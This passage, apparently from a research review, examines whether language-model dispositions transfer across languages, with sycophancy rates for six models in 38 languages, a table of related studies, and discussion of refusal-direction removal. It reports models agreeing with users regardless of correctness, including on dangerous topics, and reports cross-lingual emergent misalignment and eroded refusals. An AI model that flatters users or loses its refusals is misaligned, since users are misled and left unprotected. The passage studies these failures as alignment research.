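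Personality traits can carry over to Chinese, at least in another model family. In *Personality Vector* (2025), researchers trained traits on English dialogue and merged them into the weights of a Korean model and a Chinese version of Llama 3.1. Both models' personalities changed in the intended direction. So a model can share some traits between languages even if its default persona differs between them.

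### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages, on 33 topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities. They didn't let the models write answers. Instead, they supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how likely the model found each:

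$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\log P(r_1 \mid q) + \log P(r_2 \mid q, r_1) + \dots + \log P(r_n \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1})\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the tokens of the reply. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher. The third group in the table is five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are nearly absent from the data developers use to train assistants.

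| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Nearly absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Shah and colleagues interpret the rise as a collapse of alignment. But a model that couldn't read Khmer and chose at random would score 50%, and most of the rates in the last column are close to that. On dangerous topics, several models exceeded 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Random choice wouldn't produce rates that high, but a model could consistently favor the agreeing replies because their words are easier to predict.

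The gap between the first and last columns was also about the same for every kind of topic. In Qwen it was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones. The researchers emphasize that dangerous topics received no extra protection, which is a concern for users. But the similar gaps suggest a general difficulty with the language more than a specific loss of values.

Sarvam-M's results fit this explanation. Its developer designed it for Indian languages, several of which are in the low-resource group, and its rate in that group is no higher than in high-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this largely to a tokenizer that splits Indian words into fewer pieces, and call the result causal evidence. But the model also had specialized training data, so the comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

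### More shared than refusals, or less?

These studies cover few models, and only three of them changed a disposition through training.

| Study | Disposition | Models | Test languages | Main training languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeber and colleagues | Political opinions | Two, with 3 and 8 billion parameters | 5 | English |
| Choenni and colleagues | Cultural values | mT5, 0.3 to 1.2 billion | 13 | Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Russian |
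| *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* | Broad misalignment | Tiny Aya, 3.35 billion | 8 | English |
| Yoo and colleagues | Assistant persona | Mainly Qwen3-32B | 31 | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Sycophancy | Six, with 7 to 24 billion | 38 | None |

For languages with plenty of text, the political results are somewhat better evidence of sharing across languages than refusal training is, because a general tendency to agree or refuse can't explain them. DPO training in English also reduced toxic text in 17 languages, which is further evidence of sharing. But the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism still comes from the refusal experiments in which Wang and colleagues removed one language's refusal direction and tested the others. None of the studies in the table includes an equivalent test for political opinions or the assistant persona.

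In languages with little training text, evidence from the other dispositions supports simple sharing no better than evidence from refusals does. Misalignment spread unevenly, the persona direction became less like the English one, and sycophancy scores moved toward chance. Weak access to a shared store could produce all three patterns, but so could the model's poor understanding of the language.

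The models that researchers trained to change a disposition had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants. Most of this training also differed from that of Hawkins and colleagues, who produced uneven losses of refusals by training on harmless instructions. DPO on manifestos trains opinions directly, while harmless instructions may mainly change how readily a model answers. If a model's political opinions stayed the same across languages while its refusals diverged, the uneven loss would be stronger evidence about how the model refuses than about where it stores its values.
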